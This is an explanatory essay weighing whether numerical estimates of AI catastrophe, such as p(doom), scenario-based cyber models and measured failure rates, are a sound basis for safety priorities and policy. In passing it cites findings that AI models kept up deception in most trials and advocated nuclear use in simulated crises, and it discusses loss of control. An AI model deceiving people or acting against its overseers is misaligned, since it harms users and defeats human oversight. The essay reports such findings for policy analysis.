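# Whether quantitative estimates of AI risk are a sound basis for setting safety priorities

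## What an AI risk estimate is and what it is used to decide

An AI risk estimate is a numerical statement of how likely a harm from artificial intelligence is, how large it would be, or both. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether such estimates are good enough to set priorities with. Suppose a foundation could spend a fixed budget on preventing AI-assisted pandemics, AI-assisted cyberattacks, or loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Some people think the foundation should estimate the three risks and compare them, while others think the numbers would be little better than guesses and that it should choose on other grounds.

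Part of the disagreement arises because people use the word "estimate" for very different numbers. They also use "risk" in different senses. Kaplan (1997) recalls in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that the Society for Risk Analysis, when it was new, set up a committee to define "risk", and that the committee gave up after four years.

### Risk as a list of scenarios

The definition that serves best here comes from two engineers who drew many of their examples from nuclear power. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, broke the question "What is the risk?" into three. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, how bad is it? One set of answers makes a triplet: a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The risk is the complete set of triplets:

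R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

For the foundation, one triplet might be a terrorist group that gets help from a chatbot in making a virus and releases it, together with the chance of this in a given year and the number of deaths. A cyberattack on a hospital would be another. The list is long, and people who have to make decisions usually want something shorter, so they multiply each scenario's damage by its probability and add up the results. The sum is the expected value. Where the damage is money, the unit is money per year, as in the engineering textbook page TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*. With deaths, the arithmetic might run like this:

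0.001 × 1,000,000 deaths = 1,000 deaths = 1 × 1,000 deaths

A foundation might compare a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people with a harm that is certain to kill a thousand people every year. Both have an expected toll of a thousand deaths a year, but the foundation could have good reasons to treat them differently. A society can recover from a thousand deaths, and the deaths show up in yearly statistics, so the foundation would soon learn whether its money was helping. It might spend money on preventing the rare disaster for decades and never find out.

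This is why Kaplan and Garrick reject the common formula "probability times consequence" and prefer "probability *and* consequence". They use a curve instead of a single number. To draw it, the analyst sorts the scenarios from mildest to worst and adds up their probabilities, starting with the worst. The curve then shows, for each level of damage, the chance of at least that much damage. Because the analyst is also unsure of the probabilities, the full picture is a family of curves, each with its own level of confidence. Anyone can still reduce the family to a single number, but Kaplan and Garrick warn that this loses a great deal of information.

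Kaplan and Garrick also address an objection that matters more for AI than it did for nuclear reactors. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents, said that no list of scenarios is ever complete and that the ones to worry about are those nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick respond by adding a category for all other scenarios and estimating its probability from the fact that none of them has occurred in all the years of operation so far. This is fair evidence for reactors, which change slowly. But AI developers replace their best models within months, so a year without such an event with old models is weak evidence about new ones.

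### Three kinds of estimate

The estimates that people quote in arguments about AI come in at least three kinds.

A whole-outcome probability, often called p(doom), is a single probability for a final outcome such as human extinction from AI. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology cites a study of superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%. Lohn explains that forecasters who give such figures are weighing the evidence for and against the outcome. They have no series of past cases to count, and in another study two groups gave answers that differed by a factor of 250.

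A scenario-based estimate starts from one path to harm and splits it into steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model combines the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt does to give an expected yearly loss in dollars. The paper first estimates this loss for attackers who make little or no use of AI (the baseline risk), then estimates how much AI adds (the uplift).

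One of the nine models covers ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a firm's data and demand payment, on small and medium firms. Its most likely baseline values are 10 criminal groups and 200 attempts per group, or 2,000 attempts a year. The figure of 10 comes from a series of judgements. The researchers start with about 700 criminal affiliates and count about 200 of these as organised groups of the right size. They assume that 80 of those groups target small and medium firms, that 32 of the 80 use the form of extortion being modelled, and that about 29% of the 32 break in by the route being modelled. Their range is 1 to 40 for the number of groups and 75 to 500 for attempts per group. Multiplying the two low ends gives 75 attempts a year, and multiplying the two high ends gives 20,000, without yet accounting for the effect of AI or the damage per attack.

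Despite this apparently serious flaw, a reader who thinks that 40 groups is too many can identify the step in the estimate they dispute, which they couldn't do with the figure 0.0038 alone. Murray and colleagues do advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

The third kind is a measured failure rate, the share of trials in which a system does something it should not. It comes closest to the simplest engineering sense of risk, which Paté-Cornell gives as the probability that a system fails within a certain time. Lohn cites evidence that AI models kept up a deception 85% of the time, and an analysis in which models advocated the use of tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. These are the firmest numbers of the three kinds because other researchers can rerun the trials to check the rate. They are also the furthest from harm, since a model's advice in a simulated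 crisis does no damage. Using the 95% figure to estimate the risk of nuclear war would require estimates of how real crises develop and how far leaders would defer to a machine, and Lohn points out that experts are ignorant of both.

Kaplan's terms help distinguish these. He calls the likelihood of a repeating event a frequency, which can be counted. For a one-off event, such as a mission to Mars, he calls it a probability, meaning a degree of confidence. When an event repeats but nobody has counted it yet, the analyst can spread a degree of confidence over the possible frequencies. Failure rates are frequencies, and p(doom) is a probability. The ransomware model falls into the third category because attacks happen every year and the experts are unsure how many.

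### Chance and ignorance

Lohn uses a six-sided die to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. You have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank, and you know nothing about the other three. How likely is the next roll to show a star?

Not knowing which face will come up is aleatory uncertainty, or chance variation, and it would remain even if you had studied every face. Not knowing what is on the three hidden faces is epistemic uncertainty, or lack of knowledge, which you could remove by turning the die over. One star on the three visible faces suggests a 1/3 chance of rolling a star, but the true chance is 1/6 if all the hidden faces are blank and 4/6 if they all have stars. Lohn calls the two ends of that range belief and plausibility, and would report them alongside the 1/3 or instead of it.

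Most of the information needed to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe is missing. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the reasons: there is little historical data, outside researchers often cannot examine the models, and developers have no blueprint of how a model works because they train it on data rather than design it part by part. More calculation with the same evidence won't fill these gaps.

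Kaplan and Garrick thought probability was the right tool even for a person with too little data, because it describes a state of knowledge and such a person has nothing else to use. They tell of a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said there was no risk in reaching for his letters, and anyone who knew about the snake would have said there was a great deal. In their view, the two judgments differ because the people know different things, and there is no further "absolute" risk for either to be wrong about. Lohn objects that a bare 1/3 looks the same whether the speaker has seen three faces or all six. Both points seem right. A probability can be a sensible summary of what someone knows and still leave out how little that is, and whether the omission matters depends on the decision.

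### Three decisions

A government that divides its attention between AI, pandemics and floods is ranking AI against other dangers. Britain's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues describe, makes this comparison on a grid with bands of likelihood and impact. Rough numbers are enough to place AI on the grid, provided that experts' estimates don't differ so much that they cover half of it. A whole-outcome probability is at least the right sort of number here, since it covers AI as a whole.

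An overall estimate, such as a 1% chance of extinction, is no use to the foundation, which is ranking work within AI safety. It doesn't show whether to hire virologists or security engineers. That decision needs a separate estimate for each path to catastrophe, and those are scarce. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, find that most research on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, and that it is hard to choose between mitigations without ways to assign probabilities to scenarios. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, expect numbers to let people compare AI risks with one another and with better-studied risks from other fields. But their cyber models count damage in dollars, and a pandemic model would presumably count deaths, so someone has to decide how to weigh dollars against deaths. The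 biggest risk is also not automatically the best one to fund. Kaplan and Garrick ask whether the extra money spent on a safer design would reduce risk more if it went to car safety or drinking water. The foundation has to ask the same about its three programmes, which means estimating how much of each risk its money would remove.

The last decision is whether a company should release a system, which can be based on either of two kinds of limit. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen, at which the developer commits to adding safeguards. A risk threshold is a level of estimated harm, stated as likelihood and severity, above which the developer or a regulator does not accept the activity. American aviation rules, for example, limit failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one per billion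 flight-hours.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that the companies building the most capable models mostly use capability thresholds, which treat a model's ability as a stand-in for risk. The harm also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well the targets defend themselves. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider risk thresholds better in principle but advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to determine whether a model is released. They recommend using the estimates to help set the capability thresholds.

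An estimate can be good enough for one of these decisions and not for another. If every figure the foundation receives is ten times too high, it can still rank the three risks correctly, because the error is the same for all of them. A company that compared the same figures with a fixed risk threshold could block models that are safe enough to release. Conversely, a company may need to know only that a risk is below its limit, and good evidence for that does not show whether the risk is larger or smaller than another. Whether estimates are good enough therefore depends on which estimates they are and what they are used to decide.

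### Ruling harm out or making it less likely

People also disagree about whether the spending should definitively prevent a harm or reduce its risk. Definitive prevention means making the harm impossible, at least under conditions that one can state. Risk reduction means making it less likely or less severe and accepting the residual risk that remains once safeguards are in place. For example, a company can rule out the misuse of a model by never building it, or make misuse less likely by building it and adding a filter against dangerous requests. Kaplan and Garrick held that safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never, in principle, zero. The industries that Touzet and colleagues surveyed, including nuclear power and aviation, use both approaches. They demand firm guarantees against the events they consider unacceptable and use probabilities for the rest.

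Five positions recur in the debate, though people who hold different positions sometimes work together. Lohn and Murray, for example, favour different methods but both co-wrote the workshop paper with Jackson and colleagues.

1. Priorities need estimates, because anyone who divides a budget is already acting on some view of how likely and how bad each harm is.
2. Probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, because neither a record of past cases nor an accepted theory stands behind them.
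3. Analysts should model risk one scenario at a time, so that experts can find the step on which they disagree.
4. Analysts should state their uncertainty without a single probability, and keep the evidence for a catastrophe, the evidence against it and plain ignorance apart.
5. Safeguards should not depend on an estimate, because people will need them most if the estimate turns out to be wrong.

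## The case that safety priorities need risk estimates

A foundation that refuses to estimate risks still has to divide its budget. Suppose it has $100 million and gives $80 million to preventing pandemics, $15 million to cybersecurity and $5 million to work on loss of control. That split makes sense only if pandemics are the greater danger, or if money goes further against them, or if other funders already give enough to work on loss of control. These are all claims about quantities, and the foundation is acting on some mixture of them even if nobody has written them down. If it divided the money equally, it would still be acting as though an extra dollar did the same amount of good in each programme.

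People who think safety priorities need estimates usually start by arguing that a rough number is better written down than kept in somebody's head, because colleagues can then challenge it. They can hold this view without believing that good numbers exist.

In *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's long-term future, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) says he would love to be pinned down to a number, because other people can then see whether they can improve on it. He objects to verbal alternatives such as "highly unlikely", which some readers take to mean one in four and others one in 50. The phrase also tends to suggest that a risk is small enough to ignore, which is a bad message when the outcome is human extinction. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* quotes a similar complaint from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasters. He points out that someone who forecasts that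 aliens "may" attack the Earth tomorrow isn't wrong if no attack comes.

Tetlock's point works best for short-term forecasts, which people can score when the date arrives. Nobody can score a forecast about the next hundred years in time to use the result, but others can still check how the forecaster arrived at the number and find where they disagree. Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at 10%, by multiplying a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does. Someone who finds the 20% far too high can replace it with 1%, which lowers the estimate to 0.5%.

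### How accurate an estimate has to be

Ord estimates the probability that each hazard will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He defines such a catastrophe as the permanent destruction of humanity's potential, which includes both extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers. His estimates are 1 in 1,000,000 for asteroids, about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, about 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 10 for AI that doesn't share human aims. His total for all hazards is 1 in 6. He offers these figures as a guide to the right order of magnitude, and says that each could easily be three times too high or too low.

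Whether an error of that size matters depends on the choice. In another example with invented numbers, two programmes cost the same and address equally bad disasters. Programme A cuts a 1% risk by a tenth, and programme B cuts a 0.01% risk by half.

A: 1% × 0.1 = 0.1 percentage points

B: 0.01% × 0.5 = 0.005 percentage points

A removes 20 times as much risk as B. If the 1% is ten times too high, A still removes twice as much. An error that multiplies both risks by the same factor doesn't change the ranking. The ranking reverses only if the estimated ratio of the two risks is more than 20 times too high. This could happen if the 1% is five times too high and the 0.01% is five times too low, which makes the ratio 25 times too high. Rough estimates are therefore enough to rank two options when the gap between the options is larger than the error in the ratio.

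The same test applies to Ord's figures. He rates AI 100,000 times as dangerous as asteroids. If his AI figure is three times too high and his asteroid figure three times too low, AI is still about 11,000 times as dangerous, so a government can safely conclude that it should worry more about AI. But he rates AI only about three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics, and that order would reverse if his AI figure were three times too high and his pandemic figure three times too low. The foundation choosing between virologists and AI researchers therefore can't decide from these numbers alone.

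Ord's estimates may also be off by more than a factor of three. The review of *The Precipice* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* points out that a more sceptical way of handling unprecedented events could lower the total risk from 1 in 6 to 1 in 1,000. If Ord's AI figure shrank in the same proportion and the others stayed the same, AI would be slightly less dangerous than climate change but still hundreds of times more dangerous than asteroids. The estimates on record for extinction from AI differ by even more than this. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* also raises the worry that readers may anchor on the exact figures despite the caveats. Someone who remembers "1 in 10" but forgets "order of magnitude" will wrongly think that the comparison with pandemics is settled.

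### How much a government should pay

Comparing programmes is enough to rank them, but deciding how much to spend on them in total requires absolute numbers, including a monetary value for a human life. American agencies already use such a value to judge rules on road safety and pollution. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the same method to disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people.

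They begin with three of Ord's whole-outcome probabilities for the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

or about 1.85% per decade. A disaster of this size would kill at least five people in nine, so each American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years. Shulman and Thornley note that this is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

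They then price a package of measures that includes vaccine prototypes, better protective equipment, a network that monitors waste water for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. Over ten years the items add up to about $320 billion, and they use $400 billion to be careful. They expect the package to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. The benefit is

B = Δp × d × N × V ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

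where Δp is the cut in risk (0.001), d is the share of people who would die (5/9), N is the population of the United States (330 million) and V is the value of a statistical life. This last term comes from what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death, scaled up to one whole life. Shulman and Thornley use $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range. Dividing by (1 + r)ᵗ discounts the benefit because it comes later than the cost, and they choose a harsh rate of 7% a year for ten years. They get $646 billion. If they count only Americans alive today, they get $517 billion, which is still more than the package costs.

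The answer depends on Δp, the amount of risk that the money removes. The 17% doesn't appear in this formula, and the total risk matters only as an upper limit on Δp. With Shulman and Thornley's inputs, the package breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. This is why they can say that their estimates needn't be accurate, and that it is often enough for the risks to exceed some low value.

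Most of the $400 billion would go to biosecurity, however, so a favourable result for the package proves little about AI. At most $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance. On the same inputs, that sum would pay for itself if it cut the chance of catastrophe this decade by about 1 in 65,000. That is a very low bar for anyone who accepts a figure near Ord's, which comes to about 1% per decade for AI, because the money would have to remove less than a five-hundredth of the risk.

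Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes on AI alone. Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in the face of a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. He then asks what share of income, s, a purely selfish population should spend each year to lower its chance of extinction. At the best level of spending,

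s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here δ is the extinction risk, v is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption, and η is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. If a life is worth $10 million, v is about 180. Jones uses a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of 0.01, both of which he considers low, and gets 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%.

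Jones's full model gives a much higher figure, 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade. Its baseline assumes the same 1% risk but more effective spending. Spending can remove at most half the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The optimal amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the runs.

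The zeros come from a simple condition. Jones works out that people should spend nothing when

ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove (0.5), T is the number of years until the danger arrives (10), and W is what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk (0.6 of a year's GDP). The baseline comes to 3, comfortably above 1. But W is proportional to the risk, so if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the product falls to 0.3 and the best policy is to spend nothing. The tipping point on this approximate rule is a risk of about a third of 1% over the decade. The superforecasters' median that Lohn cites, 0.38% by 2100, works out at about 0.05% per decade, well below it. So the superforecasters' number and Jones's own number lead to opposite policies in the same model.

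The case for spending depends on how much risk reduction money can buy as well as on the size of the risk, and the two calculations make very different assumptions about what money can buy. In Jones's baseline, spending the whole of American GDP, roughly $28 trillion, removes a quarter of a 1% risk, which comes to about $11 trillion for every 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect to buy the same reduction for less than $400 billion. They consider three hazards and he considers one, so the figures need not match, but a gap of nearly thirty times is hard to ignore. If Shulman and Thornley are right about what AI safety work costs and can achieve, even the superforecasters' figure would justify their $10 billion, provided that the money removed about 3% of the risk.

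Nobody has measured this input. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and to agree that their package would avert a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They may well be right, but they acknowledge that this is a judgement of plausibility. Jones deals with the uncertainty by trying a wide range of values, and he told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he can't say exactly what the right number is. His calculation does show that to justify spending nothing, one would have to believe that the risk is very low, that money does very little to reduce it, or some combination of the two.

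### Uncertainty is not reassurance

Some people respond to the uncertainty about AI risk by worrying less. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued for going ahead with AI. He said nobody can foresee the long-run effects of such an important technology, just as nobody who saw the first printing presses could have foreseen their effects on Europe. He regarded extinction as one distant possibility among many and distrusted long chains of argument about any of them. He also pointed out that if America stopped, China might not.

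The blogger Scott Alexander replied that Cowen had committed the "safe uncertainty fallacy", Alexander's term for concluding that things will be fine because we cannot know what will happen. Alexander imagined astronomers spotting an enormous alien starship on its way to Earth, and argued that having no idea what the aliens wanted would not comfort anyone.

The fallacy is real, but Cowen didn't quite commit it, because he also argued from history. He said that societies have repeatedly adopted disruptive technologies without being able to predict the results, and are better off on the whole, and that stopping has unpredictable consequences too. This is a respectable argument, but it is also an estimate, because Cowen groups AI with technologies like the printing press and infers from that group that the odds are good. Someone who groups AI with alien starships will infer something else. Cowen's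 agnosticism doesn't remove the need to say which group is the right one and how much can be inferred from it.

Uncertainty doesn't favour a high number either. A person who knows nothing could say 50% by listing two outcomes (catastrophe or no catastrophe), 33% by listing three (catastrophe, stagnation and prosperity), or 1% by listing a hundred, and would have no basis for choosing among the lists. An estimate should start instead from evidence about similar cases. A passenger who knows nothing about a particular airline flight should expect it to land safely, because flights nearly always do, while an engineer who knows equally little about a particular new rocket should expect trouble on its first launch. People who tell a pessimist to lower her estimate because the future is hard to predict are assuming that AI is like the airline flight, which is the point in dispute. The computer scientists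 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude instead from the same ignorance that governments shouldn't base policy on these probabilities at all.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If priorities follow expected value, a large enough loss can outweigh everything else, however unlikely it is. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging. In a version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with something far more valuable. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the stranger asks how likely it is that he will keep his word, then raises the promised reward until handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it. The stranger can do this for any probability above zero that Pascal names.

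The same thing can happen with extinction. Suppose that 10 quadrillion people (an invented number) will live in the future if humanity survives. A project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion saves 10,000 lives in expectation, so it ranks above a hospital that saves 9,000 people for certain. Almost nobody would accept that ranking, and a fundraiser could claim a one-in-a-trillion reduction for nearly any project.

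Defenders of estimates reply, reasonably, that the probabilities in the AI case aren't tiny. Figures like Ord's imply that AI is more likely than a car accident to kill a given American in the next ten years, and societies spend money on car safety without anyone objecting that the risk is too small to justify it.

Shulman and Thornley add another reply that also works against people who think the risk is much lower. They agree that arguments from the vast number of future people go too far, since governments that followed them would demand extreme sacrifices from living citizens for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would never accept. So Shulman and Thornley count only near-term benefits, which limits the stakes. On their inputs, cutting the risk by one in a billion is worth about $1.3 million before discounting, which might justify a small research project but not an entire national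 budget. Jones's zeros also illustrate that when the stakes are limited, a small enough risk drops out of the calculation, which never happens in Pascal's case.

The weakest point of the reply seems to me to be that it is a better defence of the whole programme than of any single grant within it. If $400 billion reduces the risk of extinction by one in a thousand, a $1 million grant reduces it by about one in 400 million. A funder has no way to tell that grant from one that achieves nothing. Car safety spending also has small effects per dollar, but tens of thousands of people die on American roads each year, and an agency can count whether deaths fall. There is no such count for extinction, so the claim that a grant reduces the risk by a particular tiny amount has to rest on an argument about how the grant would help.

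### Large risks and useful work

The biggest risk may be one that nobody can do anything about, or one that already has plenty of money. To decide where an extra dollar will do the most good, many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they help most, look at importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is the size of the problem, tractability is how much of it would go away if its resources grew by a given percentage, and neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar would increase those resources. Multiplying the three gives the good done per dollar.

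Ord uses this framework but concentrates on importance. Where people have no idea which risks are more tractable, he recommends his Principle of Proportionality, which says the world should divide its resources among risks according to how much each contributes to the total. *A Critique of The Precipice* objects that he gives tractability little attention while admitting that it is a key part of the answer. It traces the principle to an earlier article by Owen Cotton-Barratt, where it appears as a conjecture without a proof. It also doubts that anyone is completely ignorant about tractability. Scientists understand pandemics fairly well, and much of the remaining work is engineering and regulation, whereas nobody has an exact account of how an AI catastrophe would unfold. The critique treats this as a reason to expect less from AI safety work.

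In the earlier example, the objection applies to the estimates that programme A cuts its risk by a tenth and B by half, not to the 1% and 0.01% estimates of the risks themselves. If A actually cuts its risk by only a three-hundredth, B is the better choice, and a more accurate estimate of the 1% risk would not reveal this.

The value of a safety measure depends just as much on what others are doing. Shulman and Thornley illustrate this with made-up numbers. In their example, there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratory practices would halve the chance of an outbreak, and a monitoring network would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but once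 someone has funded the network, safer laboratories remove only half as much, a quarter of a point. This favours neglected areas such as AI. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic risk from AI at under $100 million a year, relying on an estimate from 2020, compared with about $3 billion that the United States spent on biosecurity in 2019.

A defender of estimates can accept all of this, since tractability and neglectedness are quantities too. A foundation that thinks pandemic work is more tractable than AI work has made a comparison, and it will choose better if it says how much more tractable. But this defense requires numbers that are even scarcer than probabilities of doom. Ord could consult experts on how likely each catastrophe is, but few people have tried to estimate how much of the danger from AI another $10 million would remove. *A Critique of The Precipice* took seven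 weeks of work on a single chapter of Ord's book, and its team still couldn't agree on whether unreliable numbers are better than none.

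## The case that probabilities of AI catastrophe should not guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think unreliable numbers are worse than none when a government uses them to make policy. Their July 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, criticizes estimates of the overall probability that AI will cause human extinction. It doesn't discuss models of particular attacks or measured failure rates.

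People in the industry still quote such probabilities. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) cites this alongside a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

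### Past cases, theory and judgement

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, an estimate such as a 10% chance of AI catastrophe can be based only on past cases, a theory, or the forecaster's own judgement.

Car insurers can estimate risk well from past accidents among similar drivers, such as those who live in the same city. This group of similar cases is called a reference class. Choosing a different group might change the estimate by about 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder to estimate from past cases. Tetlock points out that a Greek exit from the euro in 2015 would have been the first of its kind, but that a forecaster could still have treated it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

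People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction from AI using reference classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people at once. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than people, or lose control of it. The risk depends mainly on those two questions. A commenter on AI as Normal Technology proposed another class, meetings between peoples with very unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs. As with Cowen's printing press and Alexander's alien starship, the choice of class largely determines the estimate, and nobody can show which choice is right.

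A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. A poker player can work out the chance of a flush from the rules without having seen a hand. For asteroids, scientists combine theory with observation. They have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can extend the pattern to impacts too large and rare for anyone to have seen. They use data from nuclear tests and some physics to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies for a long time and ruin harvests worldwide. They can then estimate how often an impact of that size occurs.

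Nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe reliably, because it depends on how the technology advances and how well people govern it, and neither follows a known law. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs as much as a brain, and then making further assumptions about how much a brain uses. Even if all these assumptions were right, the estimates would not show how likely people are to lose control of such an AI.

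That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesswork when neither cases nor theory support it. In the forecasting tournament they consider the best of its kind, the more worried AI experts gave estimates at least 100 times higher than those of the less worried superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor also judged the participants' reasons to be the sort of speculation anyone might offer. One suggestion was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

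This is a convincing argument against precise numbers. But Narayanan and Kapoor go further and conclude that forecasters' hunches are no more credible than anybody else's. That would follow if the evidence were worthless, but it is only thin. Tests in which models deceive people are some evidence about loss of control, and so are the precautions that companies take. Such evidence is too weak to distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% risk, but it is enough to make 99.9% implausible, and probably one in a billion too.

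### What the argument leaves alone

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using AI extinction forecasts in public policy. They don't object to academics making such forecasts, and they think the forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. They also have no objection in principle to putting a probability on a one-off event, and they accept that better evidence could one day change their minds about AI.

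Narayanan and Kapoor argue on political grounds that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, and that it shouldn't restrict them on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who offers odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, because others are free to ignore them. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a restriction on open models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run. The restriction would burden the people and companies that benefit from such models, and the government would have to convince them that a speculative future risk justified the sacrifice.

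So the foundation with $100 million to divide may use Ord's figures, since it coerces nobody. A government that funds safety research is a less clear case, because it spends taxpayers' money but forbids nothing. The objection applies most strongly to bans and licences, so much of the debate about priorities falls outside it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also welcome forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores or effects on the economy, because forecasters can build up a track record on them. But they warn that it matters how a milestone is defined. When they wrote, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined intelligence by exams in maths, physics and computer science. In their view, passing those exams doesn't even show whether AI can replace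 a worker.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object on practical grounds that experts turn vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, who then chaired America's Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would reserve that label for a number about a thousand times lower. Journalists can also misreport a number. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that Hubinger's figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it, and changes his "within the next decade" to "by 2030". But people also misread words like "unlikely", so these errors are better reasons to explain a number carefully than to withhold it.

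### Whether a track record could help

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a forecaster's record is almost no evidence of her skill at predicting very unlikely events, and so gives people little reason to trust a probability she can't explain.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. Those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the truth. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a probability ten thousand times too high. They find that being 95% sure F gets the better score would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It would take about a trillion under the Brier score, which is the squared difference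 between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

To see why, call G's floor ε, which here is 0.01. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below ε, and these make up a fraction ε of the total. On those events, F's average lead is roughly ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score. Over all events, the lead is therefore roughly ε² or ε³. Luck also affects the scores, but its effect on the average of N forecasts shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. F's lead becomes visible only once 1/√N is smaller than the lead, so N must be larger than 1 divided by the square of the lead:

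Logarithmic score: N ≈ 1 ÷ (ε²)² = 1/ε⁴ = 100 million

Brier score: N ≈ 1 ÷ (ε³)² = 1/ε⁶ = 1 trillion

These figures are rough because they leave out constants. Including them raises the logarithmic figure to about 2 billion, so the problem as Narayanan and Kapoor set it up is even harder than they say.

However, they have F and G forecast different events, whereas forecasting tournaments usually give everyone the same questions. The following calculation, which is not in their essay, shows how much this matters. If F and G answer the same questions, they give identical forecasts on 99 out of 100 and get identical scores on them, so most of the luck cancels out. On the remaining questions, F gains a little whenever the event doesn't happen and usually loses much more when it does. Under the logarithmic score, F's average lead per question is about ε²/4. The variance of the lead, which measures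 how much it jumps around from one question to the next, is also about ε²/4. For 95% confidence, the average lead has to be 1.645 times its standard error, which gives:

N ≈ 1.645² × (ε²/4) ÷ (ε²/4)² ≈ 10.8/ε² ≈ 108,000

Only about 1,100 of these questions, those with a true probability below 1%, separate the two forecasters. Organisers could identify them by F's forecasts, which are also below 1%, and ask only those. Only five or six of the 1,100 events would probably happen, so the formula slightly underestimates the number of questions needed. A more exact calculation gives about 1,400, and the Brier score requires a similar number. A large forecasting project could probably manage that many.

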